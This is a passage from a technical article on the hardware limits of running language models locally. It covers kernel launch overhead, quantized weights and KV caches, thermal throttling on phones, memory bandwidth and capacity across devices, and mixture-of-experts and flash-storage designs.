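Chen then tested whether launches were the cause by using CUDA Graphs, an NVIDIA feature that records the sequence of kernels once and replays it as a unit. The kernels stay the same, but the CPU no longer launches them one by one. Chen decided in advance that a speedup below about 1.15 times on the H100, or above that on the L4, would count against the explanation. The H100 became 1.26 times as fast on average over ten sessions, and the L4 only 1.03 times.

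Launch overhead explains only part of the gap. In the ten sessions, removing it cut the H100's time from 14.8 to 11.8 milliseconds, which is still more than twice the floor and leaves about 70% of the gap. Chen calls launch overhead the binding constraint on the H100, but these measurements don't support a claim that strong.

*The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) gives independent evidence of idle time. On an H200, a close relative of the H100, kernels were running less than half of the time when the software launched them individually.

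Neither study tested gaming cards, but the RTX 5090 has nearly as much bandwidth as the A100, which reached only 31% of its limit in Chen's test. Quantization makes overhead matter more because it shortens the time spent reading the model but not the time spent on kernel launches. An RTX 5090 can read a 4.5 GB model in 2.5 milliseconds. If launches added the 3 milliseconds that Chen removed on the H100, the card would run at less than half its limit. Good software avoids much of this overhead, and Sanyal and colleagues note that llama.cpp already uses CUDA Graphs on the Orin.

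### When 4-bit weights bring no speedup

Chen also compared 4-bit versions of the same Qwen model on the L4, where bandwidth clearly limited the 16-bit version. Reading a quarter as many bytes should have cut the time per token to about 13 milliseconds.

| Weights and software on the L4 | Time per token | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 62.3 ms | – |
| 4 bits, bitsandbytes | 59.4 ms | 1.05× |
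| 4 bits, AWQ with Marlin | 45.2 ms | 1.38× |
| 4.25 bits, ExLlamaV2 | 17.4 ms | 3.59× |

The slowest of these programs, bitsandbytes, expands the weights to 16 bits in a separate step before multiplying them. Chen attributes its poor result to the extra data and kernels this involves. Marlin multiplies packed weights directly, but its developers tuned it for an older generation of graphics processors. ExLlamaV2 has code for the L4's generation and got most of the expected speedup.

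A 4-bit model thus takes up less memory but does not necessarily run faster. The choice of program can affect speed as much as using a far more expensive card. With ExLlamaV2, the L4 took only about 1.5 times as long per token as the H100 did with the 16-bit model and CUDA Graphs.

### Heat and power

Phones cool themselves without a fan and slow their chips down when they get too hot. *LLM Inference at the Edge* (Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues, 2026) tested several devices by having each write 20 long answers, with one-second pauses between them, using a 4-bit model with 1.5 billion weights. An iPhone 16 Pro slowed from 40.5 tokens per second to 23.7, with most of the drop in the first few answers. A Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra fell from a peak of 12.2 to about 10.4, even with its screen off and the prompt split into small pieces to keep it cool.

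Running a model at a slower setting can let a phone generate more text before it gets too hot. In *EnerInfer* (2026), a device running a similar model at full speed reached its surface temperature limit after 40 seconds and 690 tokens. At a more energy-efficient setting, it lasted 165 seconds and generated 1,784 tokens. *ThermE* (2026) reports that built-in heat protection on small devices lowers the clock speed in stages, which slows both prefill and decode.

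Heat explains only part of these results. Tummalapalli and colleagues used a model that takes up less than 1 GB, so a phone that reads 50 GB/s could in theory generate more than 50 tokens per second. The iPhone came fairly close when cool. The Galaxy reached about a quarter of the theoretical rate at its best, and when its graphics processor slowed from 1,000 MHz to around 750 MHz, generation slowed by 15%. If bandwidth had been the only limit and the memory had kept its speed, the lower processor clock should have made little difference.

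Software is a likely reason, since the two phones ran different programs. The Galaxy needed 91 seconds to process a 258-token prompt that took the iPhone about half a second. The researchers attribute the delay to their own setting, which processed the prompt in small pieces. This kept the phone cool but made prefill inefficient.

Power management can slow a phone down even when it is cool. Phones lower the clock speed of a graphics processor that seems underused, and the processor is less busy during decode than during prefill. *Dissecting the Impact of Mobile DVFS Governors on LLM Inference Performance* (2025) found that the clock speed is often too low during decode, which delays each token and wastes energy. During prefill, the automatic setting was close to the best one.

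Tummalapalli and colleagues also tested a laptop with an RTX 4050 graphics card. On battery, the card drew about 34 watts, although it can use 75, and kept up a steady 132 tokens per second. They say battery power limited it, but they did not repeat the test with the laptop plugged in.

Their last device was a Raspberry Pi 5 with a Hailo-10H, an add-on chip rated at 40 trillion operations per second. It generated 6.9 tokens per second, which uses about 0.05% of that capacity. The researchers attribute the low speed to the chip's memory bandwidth, but they do not give a figure for it, and they mention other possible causes, such as work that the Raspberry Pi's own processor does for each token. The result shows that a chip's arithmetic rating is a poor guide to decode speed, but it is weak evidence about what the limit was.

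### When bandwidth is the limit

Memory bandwidth limits decoding speed when there is one user, the model takes up several gigabytes, the processor is reasonably strong and the software reads the quantized weights efficiently. Laptops like the M5 and the 64 GB/s edge chip meet these conditions. On such devices, increasing the bandwidth or shrinking the model file raises speed almost proportionally.

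The memory limit holds only partly on the fastest graphics cards and on phones that are hot or run inefficient software. More bandwidth or fewer bits can still help there, but by less than the speed ceiling predicts, because kernel launches, unpacking weights or a reduced clock speed add to the time, and better software may help more than better memory.

Arithmetic limits speed more than memory does during prefill, in batches large enough to keep the arithmetic units busy, and on processors as weak as the Jetson Nano's. A device's arithmetic speed therefore matters more for summarising long documents in a few sentences, while memory bandwidth matters more when most questions are short and the answers long.

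## Capacity, bandwidth and storage as three separate limits

A device without enough memory for a language model may be short of any of three things, and more of one does not make up for a shortage of another. Memory capacity determines whether the model runs at all, memory bandwidth determines how fast it generates text, and storage determines how many models the device can keep and how quickly they load.

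The largest Gemma 4 model has 31 billion weights and needs about 17.5 GB at 4 bits. A laptop with 16 GB of working memory cannot hold it, however fast that memory is. NVIDIA's DGX Spark has 128 GB, enough for seven copies, but it reads memory at 273 GB/s, which limits it to generating about 16 tokens per second, and another 128 GB would not raise that limit.

Google's estimates for the five sizes of Gemma 4 at 4 bits, which include some overhead, add up to 46 GB. Storing all five on a phone leaves less space for photos and apps. Storage speed affects how long a model takes to load. An older phone whose flash reads 0.45 GB/s takes 10 seconds to load a 4.5 GB model, while a phone with the newest flash takes about half a second. Once the model is loaded, how fast either phone generates text depends on the speed of its working memory. Loading also takes noticeable time on the largest desktops,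 where a 384 GB model takes more than a minute at 6 GB/s.

### What current devices can hold

At 4.5 bits per weight, a billion weights take up 0.56 GB. The table below assumes that weights can fill half of a phone's memory, in line with Li and colleagues' budget of 8 GB out of 16, and three quarters of the memory on other devices. The rest is for the system, other programs and the KV cache. The last column gives the maximum speed of a dense model (one that uses all its weights for every token) that fills the space available for weights.

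| Device | Memory | Bandwidth | Largest model at 4.5 bits | Ceiling with that model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-board computer: Raspberry Pi 5 | 16 GB | 17 GB/s | 21 billion weights | 1.4 tokens/s |
| Phone: Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 | 24 GB | 77 GB/s | 21 billion | 6.4 tokens/s |
| Laptop: Apple M5 | 32 GB | 153 GB/s | 43 billion | 6.4 tokens/s |
| Small desktop: Mac mini, M5 Pro | 64 GB | 307 GB/s | 85 billion | 6.4 tokens/s |
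| Laptop: MacBook Pro, M5 Max | 128 GB | 614 GB/s | 170 billion | 6.4 tokens/s |
| Graphics card: NVIDIA RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 43 billion | 75 tokens/s |
| Desktop: NVIDIA DGX Spark | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 170 billion | 2.8 tokens/s |
| Desktop: AMD Strix Halo | 128 GB | 256 GB/s | 170 billion | 2.7 tokens/s |
| Desktop: Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 512 GB | 1,200 GB/s | 680 billion | 3.1 tokens/s |

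Each row shows the largest memory option. The figures for the M5 Pro come from Apple, those for the M5 Max from MacRumors' *Apple Debuts M5 Pro and M5 Max Chips* (2026), those for the M5 Ultra from Apple (2026) and those for the Spark from NVIDIA. Strix Halo is the code name of AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395. For the phone chip, Jon Peddie Research lists up to 24 GB of memory at 9,600 million transfers per second, which gives 77 GB/s over the 64-bit connection usual in phones. Many flagship phones have only 16 GB, which limits them to about 14 billion weights.

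Apple doubles both capacity and bandwidth from the M5 to the M5 Pro, and again from the M5 Pro to the M5 Max. Each machine can therefore hold a model twice as large as the previous one could and generate text with it at the same speed, slightly faster than most adults read. The Spark and Strix Halo have the same capacity as the M5 Max but less than half its bandwidth. The RTX 5090 has no more capacity than the M5 laptop but reads its memory almost 12 times as fast.

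A maker can therefore advertise a model size that fits on the device but runs very slowly. NVIDIA's *Hardware Overview* lists support for models of up to 200 billion weights on one Spark. At 4.5 bits per weight, such a model takes up 112.5 GB, which fits in memory, but a dense model of that size can generate at most 2.4 tokens per second.

Advertised generation speeds mean little without a model size. Qualcomm advertises "generative AI at 30 tokens per second" for a Windows laptop chip that reads memory at 135 GB/s. To reach that speed without speculative decoding, the chip can read at most 4.5 GB per token, about the size of a dense model with 8 billion weights. Under the same conditions, the laptop could not exceed 8 tokens per second with the 31-billion-weight Gemma 4.

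### Why arithmetic ratings predict decode speed poorly

Makers usually advertise AI hardware by its TOPS, or trillions of operations per second. A 4-bit model needs about 4 operations per byte read from memory when generating text for one user, so the Spark, at 273 GB/s, can use about 1.1 trillion operations per second. NVIDIA rates it at up to 1,000 trillion, but a tenth of that would allow the same maximum generation speed because memory bandwidth sets the limit.

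Ratings are also hard to compare because they can assume different kinds of arithmetic. The Spark's is eight times the 122 trillion of the Intel laptop chip discussed earlier. NVIDIA (2025) states in a footnote that this figure is theoretical and assumes 4-bit arithmetic with zero-skipping, whereas Intel's normally refers to 8-bit arithmetic. If leaving out zero-skipping and moving to 8 bits each halve the speed, the Spark's rating falls to about 250 trillion, twice the laptop's. Its bandwidth is 1.8 times the laptop's, so it can decode at most 1.8 times as fast.

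The gap between arithmetic and bandwidth has widened in Apple's desktop chips as well as its laptop chips. According to Apple (2026), the M5 Ultra has up to 4.5 times the peak AI arithmetic of its predecessor, the M3 Ultra, but only 50% more memory bandwidth. In Apple's tests, the new chip processed prompts up to 4 times as fast, but its bandwidth allows decode to be at most 1.5 times as fast. Compared with its predecessor, the M6 has up to twice the peak arithmetic in its neural processor, nearly 30% more in its graphics processor and about 10% more bandwidth.

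Measurements on two small devices fit this pattern. Google's *Bring state-of-the-art agentic skills to the edge with Gemma 4* (2026) reports that a Raspberry Pi 5, running on its CPU, processes 133 prompt tokens per second (prefill) and generates 7.6 (decode). A Qualcomm Dragonwing IQ8 with an NPU processes 3,700 and generates 31. The NPU board is 28 times as fast in prefill but only 4 times as fast in decode. Part of the decode gain may come from faster memory, since the boards differ in more than arithmetic.

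### Sharing the memory with other apps

On a phone, a model competes with other apps for bandwidth as well as capacity. Xin and colleagues measured the effect on a OnePlus 13 with a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B running on the NPU. They opened 25 popular apps, one at a time, and swiped continuously while the model ran. The share of frames that stuttered rose by 153%, and in Discord it reached nearly 18 times its normal level. The model slowed by only 1.0% in prefill and 1.6% in decode.

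The researchers then checked which resource the apps were short of. The phone's other processors were no busier than before, their clock speeds had not dropped, and the data they needed was in on-chip memory about as often as usual. But when it wasn't, getting it from working memory took 3.5 times as long.

The apps' memory requests have to wait because the phone gives the NPU's requests priority. Chip designers chose this for tasks such as video recording, where a late read loses a frame. A language model that summarises notifications in the background gets the same priority, although nobody would notice a short delay.

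Xin and colleagues' remedy, a program called Sereno, uses speculative decoding. Sereno times each layer of the draft model, which takes less than a millisecond. If a layer takes longer than usual, another app is probably using the memory, so Sereno skips the draft model's remaining guesses and goes straight to checking. It fills the empty places with guesses based on word sequences that have already come up. Checking uses less bandwidth because the NPU does more arithmetic for each weight it reads. Sereno can also add pauses of a millisecond or two between parts of the check.

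Across 30 apps, including five games, Sereno cut stutter by an average of 58.5% compared with the same NPU software without it. About 6.2% of frames still stuttered, compared with 4.9% when no model was running. The model also generated text 26% faster. This gain comes from speculative decoding, and yielding to other apps reduces it. In social media apps, ordinary speculative decoding reached 19.8 tokens per second with 15.4% of frames stuttering, while Sereno reached 16.0 with 8.1%. Capping the NPU at about half its clock speed was worse on both measures, at 6.7 tokens per second with 18.6% of frames stuttering.

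Sereno needs another 0.86 GB of working memory, mostly for the draft model, so it reduces the demand on bandwidth by using more capacity. Most of the tests also ran the model continuously, which few people do on their phones. When the researchers ran it in bursts alongside light apps, only 1.6 to 2.5% of frames stuttered without Sereno, and 0.7 to 1.2% with it.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model needs much more capacity than bandwidth. Much of each layer consists of blocks of weights called experts. For every token, a small component called the router picks a few experts in each layer, and the chip reads only those and the weights that all tokens share.

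OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b has about 117 billion weights, of which about 5 billion are active for any one token. At 4.5 bits per weight, the whole model takes 66 GB of memory, but the chip reads only 2.8 GB per token. A dense model of the same size would take the same amount of memory, and the chip would have to read all 66 GB for each token.

| Device | gpt-oss-120b | Dense model with 117 billion weights |
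|---|---|---|
| AMD Strix Halo | 91 tokens/s | 3.9 tokens/s |
| NVIDIA DGX Spark | 97 tokens/s | 4.1 tokens/s |
| MacBook Pro, M5 Max | 218 tokens/s | 9.3 tokens/s |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 427 tokens/s | 18 tokens/s |
| NVIDIA RTX 5090 | does not fit | does not fit |

These speeds are upper limits, and real speeds fall further below them than with a dense model. The Spark reads 2.8 GB in 10 milliseconds, so each millisecond of fixed overhead adds a tenth to that time. But the ratio between the columns is 23 to 1, which leaves ample room for overhead.

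A dense model with 5 billion weights would have the same speed ceiling as gpt-oss-120b and would fit on a phone. The larger model needs another 63 GB of memory for weights that are idle most of the time, but it is more capable and runs at the speed of a small model. This suits machines like the Spark and Strix Halo, which have plenty of fairly slow memory, but does little for a graphics card with 32 GB of very fast memory.

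Gemma 4 comes in both designs at similar sizes. Google puts the 4-bit mixture-of-experts version, with 26 billion weights and 4 billion active, at 14.4 GB, only 18% less than the dense version with 31 billion weights. Google advises loading all 26 billion weights because the router may pick any expert for the next token. On a laptop with an M5, the ceiling is about 68 tokens per second for the mixture-of-experts model and 9 for the dense one.

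The speed advantage shrinks when the chip processes many tokens together, because different tokens need different experts. In Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the router picks 8 of 256 experts for each token in each layer. If it picked at random, 32 tokens would together need about 64% of the experts in a layer. Real choices are not random, but a long prompt, a large batch or the checking step in speculative decoding still makes the chip read much more of the model than a single token does.

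### Keeping weights in storage

A phone has ten or more times as much storage as working memory, but running a model from storage is much slower. A phone that reads working memory at 77 GB/s can read a 4.5 GB model in 0.06 seconds. Reading the same model from flash storage takes between 0.45 and 1.1 seconds, in line with the roughly one second per token that Wang and colleagues measured. A dense model with 20 billion weights would take up to 2.7 seconds per token from flash.

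Storage therefore helps only if the device can avoid reading most of the weights. *LLM in a flash* (Alizadeh, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2023), an early attempt from Apple, tested this on a laptop with an M1 Max chip. The test used OPT 6.7B, an older Meta model, at 16 bits, with enough working memory for about half of the model. The table shows how the time spent reading from flash fell with each added technique.

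| Technique added | Read per token | Flash speed | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: read everything | 13.4 GB | 6.1 GB/s | 2,196 ms |
| Keep half the model in working memory | 6.7 GB | 6.1 GB/s | 1,090 ms |
| Predict which weights the token needs | 0.9 GB | 1.25 GB/s | 738 ms |
| Keep the weights that recent tokens used | 0.2 GB | 1.25 GB/s | 164 ms |
| Store weights used together side by side | 0.2 GB | 2.25 GB/s | 87 ms |

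The prediction step works because about 97% of the intermediate values in OPT's largest layers are zero, and weights multiplied only by zero don't affect the result. A small network predicts which values will not be zero. This step cut the data read from flash by a factor of seven but the read time by only a third, because flash is much slower at many small scattered reads than at one long one. Storing related weights side by side recovered some of that speed.

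The method depends on many of the model's activations being zero. OPT has these zeros because it uses the ReLU activation function. Researchers had to swap ReLU into Falcon 7B and Llama 2 and retrain them before the method worked on those models. More recent models are designed from the start to keep some of their weights outside fast memory.

Google's small Gemma models use per-layer embeddings to keep some of their weights out of accelerator memory. An ordinary model looks up each token once, in a table at the start. With per-layer embeddings, every layer also has its own small table entry for each token. Sanseviero and Ballantyne (2025), in *Introducing Gemma 3n*, describe two models with 5 and 8 billion weights, of which only about 2 and 4 billion have to be in the memory of the GPU or other accelerator. The rest are mostly table entries, which the CPU can handle.

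Tables are easy to keep in slow memory because the device needs only one token's entries at a time. Gemma's tables hold some 3 billion weights for roughly 262,000 tokens, which is about 11,000 weights per token, or about 6 kilobytes at 4 bits. Gemma 4 uses the same design in its two smallest models, E2B and E4B (the "E" stands for "effective"). On some devices, Google runs E2B in less than 1.5 GB of working memory by using 2-bit and 4-bit weights and memory-mapping the tables. With memory-mapping, the operating system leaves the file in storage and fetches only the parts that the program requests.

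Mixture-of-experts models are harder to run from storage than lookup tables because each token needs far more data from the experts, even though most of the model's weights are idle at any moment. In *Paging the Experts*, Shams (2026) ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on an iPhone 17 Pro Max with its experts in storage. The 4-bit model takes up 20.4 GB, more than the phone's working memory, yet the app's memory use peaked at under 3 GB. The model generated about 1.8 to 3.2 tokens per second.

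For each token, this model needs 8 experts in each of 40 layers, or 566 MB in total. Shams kept recently used experts in a cache in working memory, discarding the one that had gone unused longest to make room for a new one. In a replay of recorded expert choices, a 512 MiB (537 MB) cache never held the expert needed, while a 576 MiB cache held it 39% of the time. The smaller cache has room for 303 experts, but at least 312 others were used before any expert was needed again, so it had already been discarded. When experts were discarded at random, the smaller cache held the needed expert 19% of the time. Even a method that knew all future choices would have found only 57% of the needed experts in the larger cache.

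Storage was only one of the things slowing the phone down. The larger cache cut the data read by about 40%, but in five comparisons made while the phone was cool, the total time fell by 8 to 16% in four and rose by 7% in the fifth. Better software could probably generate text faster on the same phone.

Apple built its largest on-device model, AFM 3 Core Advanced, around this problem. The model has 20 billion weights and uses 1 to 4 billion of them at a time, depending on the task. Apple states that the full model stays in flash storage and that flash is too slow to swap experts for every token. A small dense component therefore reads the prompt and picks a fixed set of experts, which the device copies into working memory. The device combines them with weights that are always in use, and the result works like an ordinary dense model. The model periodically picks again as the answer gets longer.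 According to *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, the component that picks the experts is a separate transformer, whereas ordinary mixture-of-experts models have routers inside their layers.

By Simon's measurements, the model uses about 2 bits per weight, so 4 billion active weights take up about 1 GB. Copying 1 GB from flash takes 0.1 to 0.24 seconds, which is barely noticeable if it happens once per prompt. If the device had to do it for every token, it could write at most 4 to 10 tokens per second, whereas a phone that reads the same 1 GB from working memory at 77 GB/s could write up to 77. The shared weights never need replacing, so each change of experts is even quicker. The drawback is that experts are chosen less precisely, because one set has to serve a whole stretch of text.

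The model reached users when Apple released its new Siri on September 14, 2026. Apple's *Foundation Model Variation within the same iOS different hardware* lists the phones that run it as the iPhone Air and the 17 Pro models, but not the basic iPhone 17, and says iPads and Macs need at least 12 GB of working memory. eWeek's *iPhone 17 Siri AI Features Missing* attributes the 12 GB threshold to the need to fit the model in memory alongside the operating system and open apps. That cannot be the whole reason if 16 billion or more of the weights stay in storage and the active ones take about 1 GB. The KV cache, the speech components and the memory that other apps need may account for the rest, but Apple has not said whether 12 GB is a technical minimum or a cautious margin.

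## The memory a conversation takes up

Besides the weights, a device needs memory for the KV cache, which grows with every token of a conversation. The cache stores keys (K) and values (V), which are lists of numbers that each layer of the model computes for every token.

For each new token, a layer also computes a query and multiplies it with the key of every token so far. The results determine each token's weight in an average of the values, which the layer uses in its output. In "The cat knocked over the vase because it was bored", the query for "it" might match the key for "cat" best, so the average would consist mostly of the value for "cat".

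A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they stay the same as the conversation goes on. The device can compute them once and keep them.

### How large the cache gets

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The 2 stands for one key and one value. Each layer matches queries with keys in several parallel units called heads. The number of key-value heads is the number of separate sets of keys and values per layer. The head dimension is how many numbers each key or value contains.

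| Model | Layers | Key-value heads | Head dimension | Cache per token, 16 bits | Cache at 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 4 | 128 | 56 KB | 1.9 GB |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 8 | 128 | 128 KB | 4.3 GB |

For Qwen2.5-7B, the formula gives 2 × 28 × 4 × 128 × 2 = 57,344 bytes, or 56 KB (1 KB = 1,024 bytes). Mistral-7B has about as many weights but needs more than twice as much cache, mainly because it has twice as many key-value heads. The last column applies only to later versions of Mistral-7B, because the first version limited attention to recent tokens. Llama-3.1-8B has the same dimensions as Mistral-7B, according to *Agent Memory Below the Prompt* (Shkolnikov, 2026).

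In Mistral, the cache for a conversation of 32,768 tokens, or about 25,000 words, takes up 4.3 GB. At 16 bits, the model's weights take up 14.5 GB, so the cache adds 30%. At 4.5 bits, the weights take up 4.1 GB, slightly less than the cache. Together they take up 8.4 GB, more than the 8 GB that Li and colleagues budget for a model on a 16 GB phone.

The device reads the cache along with the weights, so the speed ceiling for the 4.5-bit Mistral on a laptop with Apple's M5 falls from 37 tokens per second at the start of a conversation to 18 at 32,768 tokens. At that length, halving the size of the weights again would reduce the data read per token by only about a quarter.

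### Documents, reasoning and agents

In a short chat, the cache takes up little memory. With Mistral-7B, the cache for a 500-token email and a 200-token reply is about 92 MB. Long documents can require far more. Llama-3.1-8B accepts up to 131,072 tokens, and a cache of that length takes up 17 GB, more than the model's weights at 16 bits.

Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, so even a short question can fill the cache. Cheong, Son and Yoo (2026) let such models write up to 32,768 tokens per problem in *Tailoring the Quantization Space for 1-Bit KV Cache Compression*. One of them, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, has 36 layers and 8 key-value heads, so an answer of that length needs 4.8 GB of cache. The model's weights take up only about 2.3 GB at 4.5 bits per weight.

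Agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and use tools such as web search, also build up long histories. *UltraQuant* (2026) lists what an agent has to keep available: its instructions, tool descriptions, retrieved documents, code and a changing plan. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploring the Potential of Ultra-Low-Bit Inference on LLM Accelerators* that separate requests each need their own cache, so agents working in parallel do too.

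Shkolnikov ran agents on a MacBook Pro with 24 GB of memory. The weights of Gemma 3 12B took 6.8 GB and the system about 7 GB, which left 10.2 GB for caches. By Shkolnikov's count, that is enough for the 16-bit caches of three agents with 8,192 tokens each. If the Mac discards an agent's cache to make room, it later has to process that agent's history again, which took 15.7 seconds for 4,096 tokens. Shkolnikov instead saved the caches to flash storage in a 4-bit format. The model could then reload a cache and start writing in about 0.6 seconds.

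### Storing fewer keys and values

Model designers can reduce the number of key-value heads. In older models such as Llama-2-7B, every query head has its own keys and values. In grouped-query attention, which Whang, Oh and colleagues (2026) describe in *Dual-QK*, several query heads share one key-value head. Mistral-7B has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads, so four query heads share each key-value head. Without sharing, its cache would take 512 KB per token, or 17 GB at 32,768 tokens. Sharing also saves bandwidth, because the chip can read a key once and use it for all four queries. But developers have to train the model this way or retrain an existing one.

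Designers can also limit some layers to recent tokens. In Gemma 3 12B, 40 of the 48 layers use only the latest 1,024 tokens, so the device can delete older keys and values from those layers. At 32,768 tokens, this reduces the 16-bit cache from 12.9 GB to 2.5 GB. Shkolnikov's budget assumes a full-length cache in every layer. Software that deleted the old entries could fit 11 agents with 8,192 tokens each into the same 10.2 GB. However, only the other eight layers can directly look up information from early in the conversation.

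The server model that Apple (2025) describes follows a similar pattern, with three layers limited to 4,096 tokens for every layer that covers the whole text. At 32,768 tokens, its cache is about a third as large as it would be if every layer covered the whole text.

Apple's 2025 on-device model, which has about 3 billion weights, shares the cache between layers. The first 62.5% of the layers compute keys and values as usual. The remaining 37.5% compute only queries and use the keys and values from the earlier layers, which makes the cache 37.5% smaller. This also shortens prefill by about the same share, because the later layers add nothing to the cache and the phone can skip them while it processes the prompt. Sharing probably saves little bandwidth during decode, though. The layers run one after another, and a long cache does not fit on the chip, so each layer has to read the shared keys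 and values from memory again.

### Rounding the cache

Users can also shrink the cache of a finished model by storing its numbers in fewer bits. Shkolnikov's 4-bit format takes up 28% as much memory as 16-bit storage, including scaling factors. Unlike the weights, the cache is created while the model runs, so the rounding has to be fast.

The simplest method spaces the available levels evenly between the smallest and largest numbers in a group. Suppose the numbers in a group range from −1 to 1, except for one that is 29. Two bits allow four levels, which would be −1, 9, 19 and 29, so every number except 29 rounds to −1.

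Keys contain such outliers, and *KIVI* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) found that they appear in the same few positions, or channels, for token after token. Its 2-bit method therefore groups keys by channel, which separates the outliers from the other numbers. It groups values by token because a layer's output usually depends on only a few important tokens, so rounding errors in the rest do little harm.

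On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, Llama-2-13B scored 66.4 with a 16-bit cache and 52.9 when Liu and colleagues grouped both keys and values by token at 2 bits. KIVI's grouping raised the score to 63.5. KIVI also keeps up to 128 recent tokens at 16 bits, which raised it to 66.2. Keeping those tokens at 16 bits made a bigger difference on school maths problems, where it raised the score from 12.2 to 20.8, compared with 22.7 for the full 16-bit cache.

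Newer methods often rotate the keys before rounding them. Rotation replaces each number in a key with a weighted sum of all of them, which spreads an outlier's size across every channel. If the software rotates the queries in the same way, their products with the keys do not change. *OSCAR* (Zhou, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) found that a standard rotation works well at 4 bits but not at 2, where Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average score on five reasoning and coding tests fell from 75.6 to 1.4. OSCAR instead chooses the rotation by measuring which combinations of channels matter most to the queries. With this rotation, the model scored 71.9. The method relies on keeping the first 64 and the latest 256 tokens at 16 bits. When Zhou and colleagues rounded those too, the model scored 0 on all five tests.

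*FlagRot* (Shao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that rotation does not always help, so its method applies rotation selectively. *WUSH-KV* (Chen, Egiazarian and colleagues, 2026) reports 2-bit results at least comparable to those of OSCAR's rotation on every model and task tested.

*D-Quant* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses shorter codes for common numbers and longer codes for rare ones. This allows eight levels for keys and six for values at an average of 2.26 bits, whereas fixed-length 2-bit codes allow only four. TaSQ (Cheong and colleagues) uses even fewer bits by replacing each group of eight numbers with the closest of 1,024 stored patterns. Identifying the pattern takes 10 bits, or 1.25 per number.

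| Method | Bits per number | Model | AIME 2025, 16 bits → rounded | Long texts, 16 bits → rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KIVI | 2.25 | Qwen3-8B | 66 → 52 | 72 → 34 (128K tokens) |
| OSCAR | 2.53 | Qwen3-8B | 70 → 67 | 78 → 45 (128K tokens) |
| D-Quant | 2.26 | Qwen3-8B | – | 72 → 71 (128K tokens) |
| TaSQ | about 1.26 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 74 → 57 | 95 → 82 (64K tokens) |

AIME 2025 is a maths contest with 30 problems, so OSCAR's loss amounts to one problem. The long-text scores come from RULER, a set of tests that includes finding facts hidden in irrelevant text. KIVI's AIME result comes from Zhou and colleagues. Its RULER result comes from Su and colleagues, who used larger groups than the KIVI paper recommends, and this probably accounts for some of the loss. Only the KIVI and D-Quant scores on long texts come from the same experiment.

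OSCAR does well on reasoning but poorly at retrieving facts from very long texts. Its results also depend on the model. With GLM-4.7, which has 358 billion weights, OSCAR lost nothing at 128K tokens, but that model is far too large for most home computers.

Cheong and colleagues report that very low precision can also make a reasoning model repeat itself until it reaches its length limit. The model then usually fails the problem, and the repeated text fills the memory that rounding was supposed to save. Some of the accuracy lost to low precision may be recoverable. *High-accuracy Low-Bit KV-Cache Quantization via Local Distribution Restoration* (Dzikanyanga, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 1-bit cache cut Llama-3.1-8B's RULER score from 84.2% to 47.8%, and that correcting the ranking of the most likely next tokens at risky steps brought it back to 83.2%.

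### Eight and four bits in practice

*UltraQuant* describes 8-bit caches as nearly lossless, but Zhang (2026), in *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs Without FP4 Hardware*, found that several models of the Qwen2 family, including Qwen2.5-7B, collapse with an 8-bit cache. The keys in the first layer of these models contain a large constant offset, which makes them hard to round accurately. Keeping just that layer at 16 bits restores the models, though one only partly. The same collapse occurs in llama.cpp, so home users can run into it too.

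At 4 bits, Zhang's own method caused losses of at most about 3.5 points on five models, but Llama-3.1-8B lost 15 points at 120,000 tokens. Very small models can lose accuracy even on short tasks. In *Don't Waste Bits! Adaptive KV-Cache Quantization for Lightweight On-Device LLMs* (2026), a 4-bit cache cut the score of a model with 135 million weights from 37.2% to 33.6% on a common-sense test where guessing yields 25%. Google's *Gemma 4 QAT models* announces a phone version of Gemma 4 with a compressed cache for longer chats, but gives neither the cache's bit width nor the loss.

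As with quantized weights, unpacking a quantized cache can cancel out the speed gained from its smaller size. For a single user with 100,000 tokens of context, OSCAR made decoding up to 3.1 times as fast on a data-centre card. D-Quant, whose codes take more work to unpack, was slower than a 16-bit cache for small batches.

Consumer hardware may benefit more from a quantized cache than data-centre hardware, because its slower memory leaves the chip more time to unpack each byte. Zhang compared 4-bit and 8-bit caches in the same software with batches of eight or more. The 4-bit cache was slower on the H200, but 1.56 to 1.69 times as fast as the 8-bit one on the L40S, a server card from the same chip generation as NVIDIA's RTX 40 gaming cards. *When Quantization Is Free* (2026) reports that a 4-bit cache on Apple's chips took up about a third of the memory of a 16-bit one. The 4-bit cache was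 faster than the 16-bit one at every length tested with Gemma 3 1B, but only at short lengths with Qwen2.5-1.5B.

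## How finished models are rounded to fewer bits

A device has to round the KV cache while the model runs, but a developer or volunteer can round the weights once, in advance, and spend hours on it. Rounding a finished model without training it further is called post-training quantization.

### Scale, round, store

The simplest method, round-to-nearest, has three steps:

1. Choose a scale for a group of weights. The scale is the distance between neighbouring permitted values.
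2. Divide each weight by the scale and round the result to the nearest whole number, which becomes the weight's code.
3. Store the codes and the scale. To use a weight, the device multiplies its code by the scale.

Suppose a group consists of the weights 0.12, −0.50, 0.31 and 0.07. Four bits can encode 16 whole numbers, and this example uses the 15 from −7 to 7. The weight furthest from zero, −0.50, should get the code −7, so the scale is 0.50 ÷ 7, or about 0.0714.

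| Weight | Weight ÷ scale | Code | Value after rounding | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.68 | 2 | 0.143 | +0.023 |
| −0.50 | −7.00 | −7 | −0.500 | 0 |
| 0.31 | 4.34 | 4 | 0.286 | −0.024 |
| 0.07 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.071 | +0.001 |

The rounding error is at most half the scale, which is 0.036 here. Each extra bit roughly halves the scale. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, estimates that this cuts the average squared error to about a quarter.

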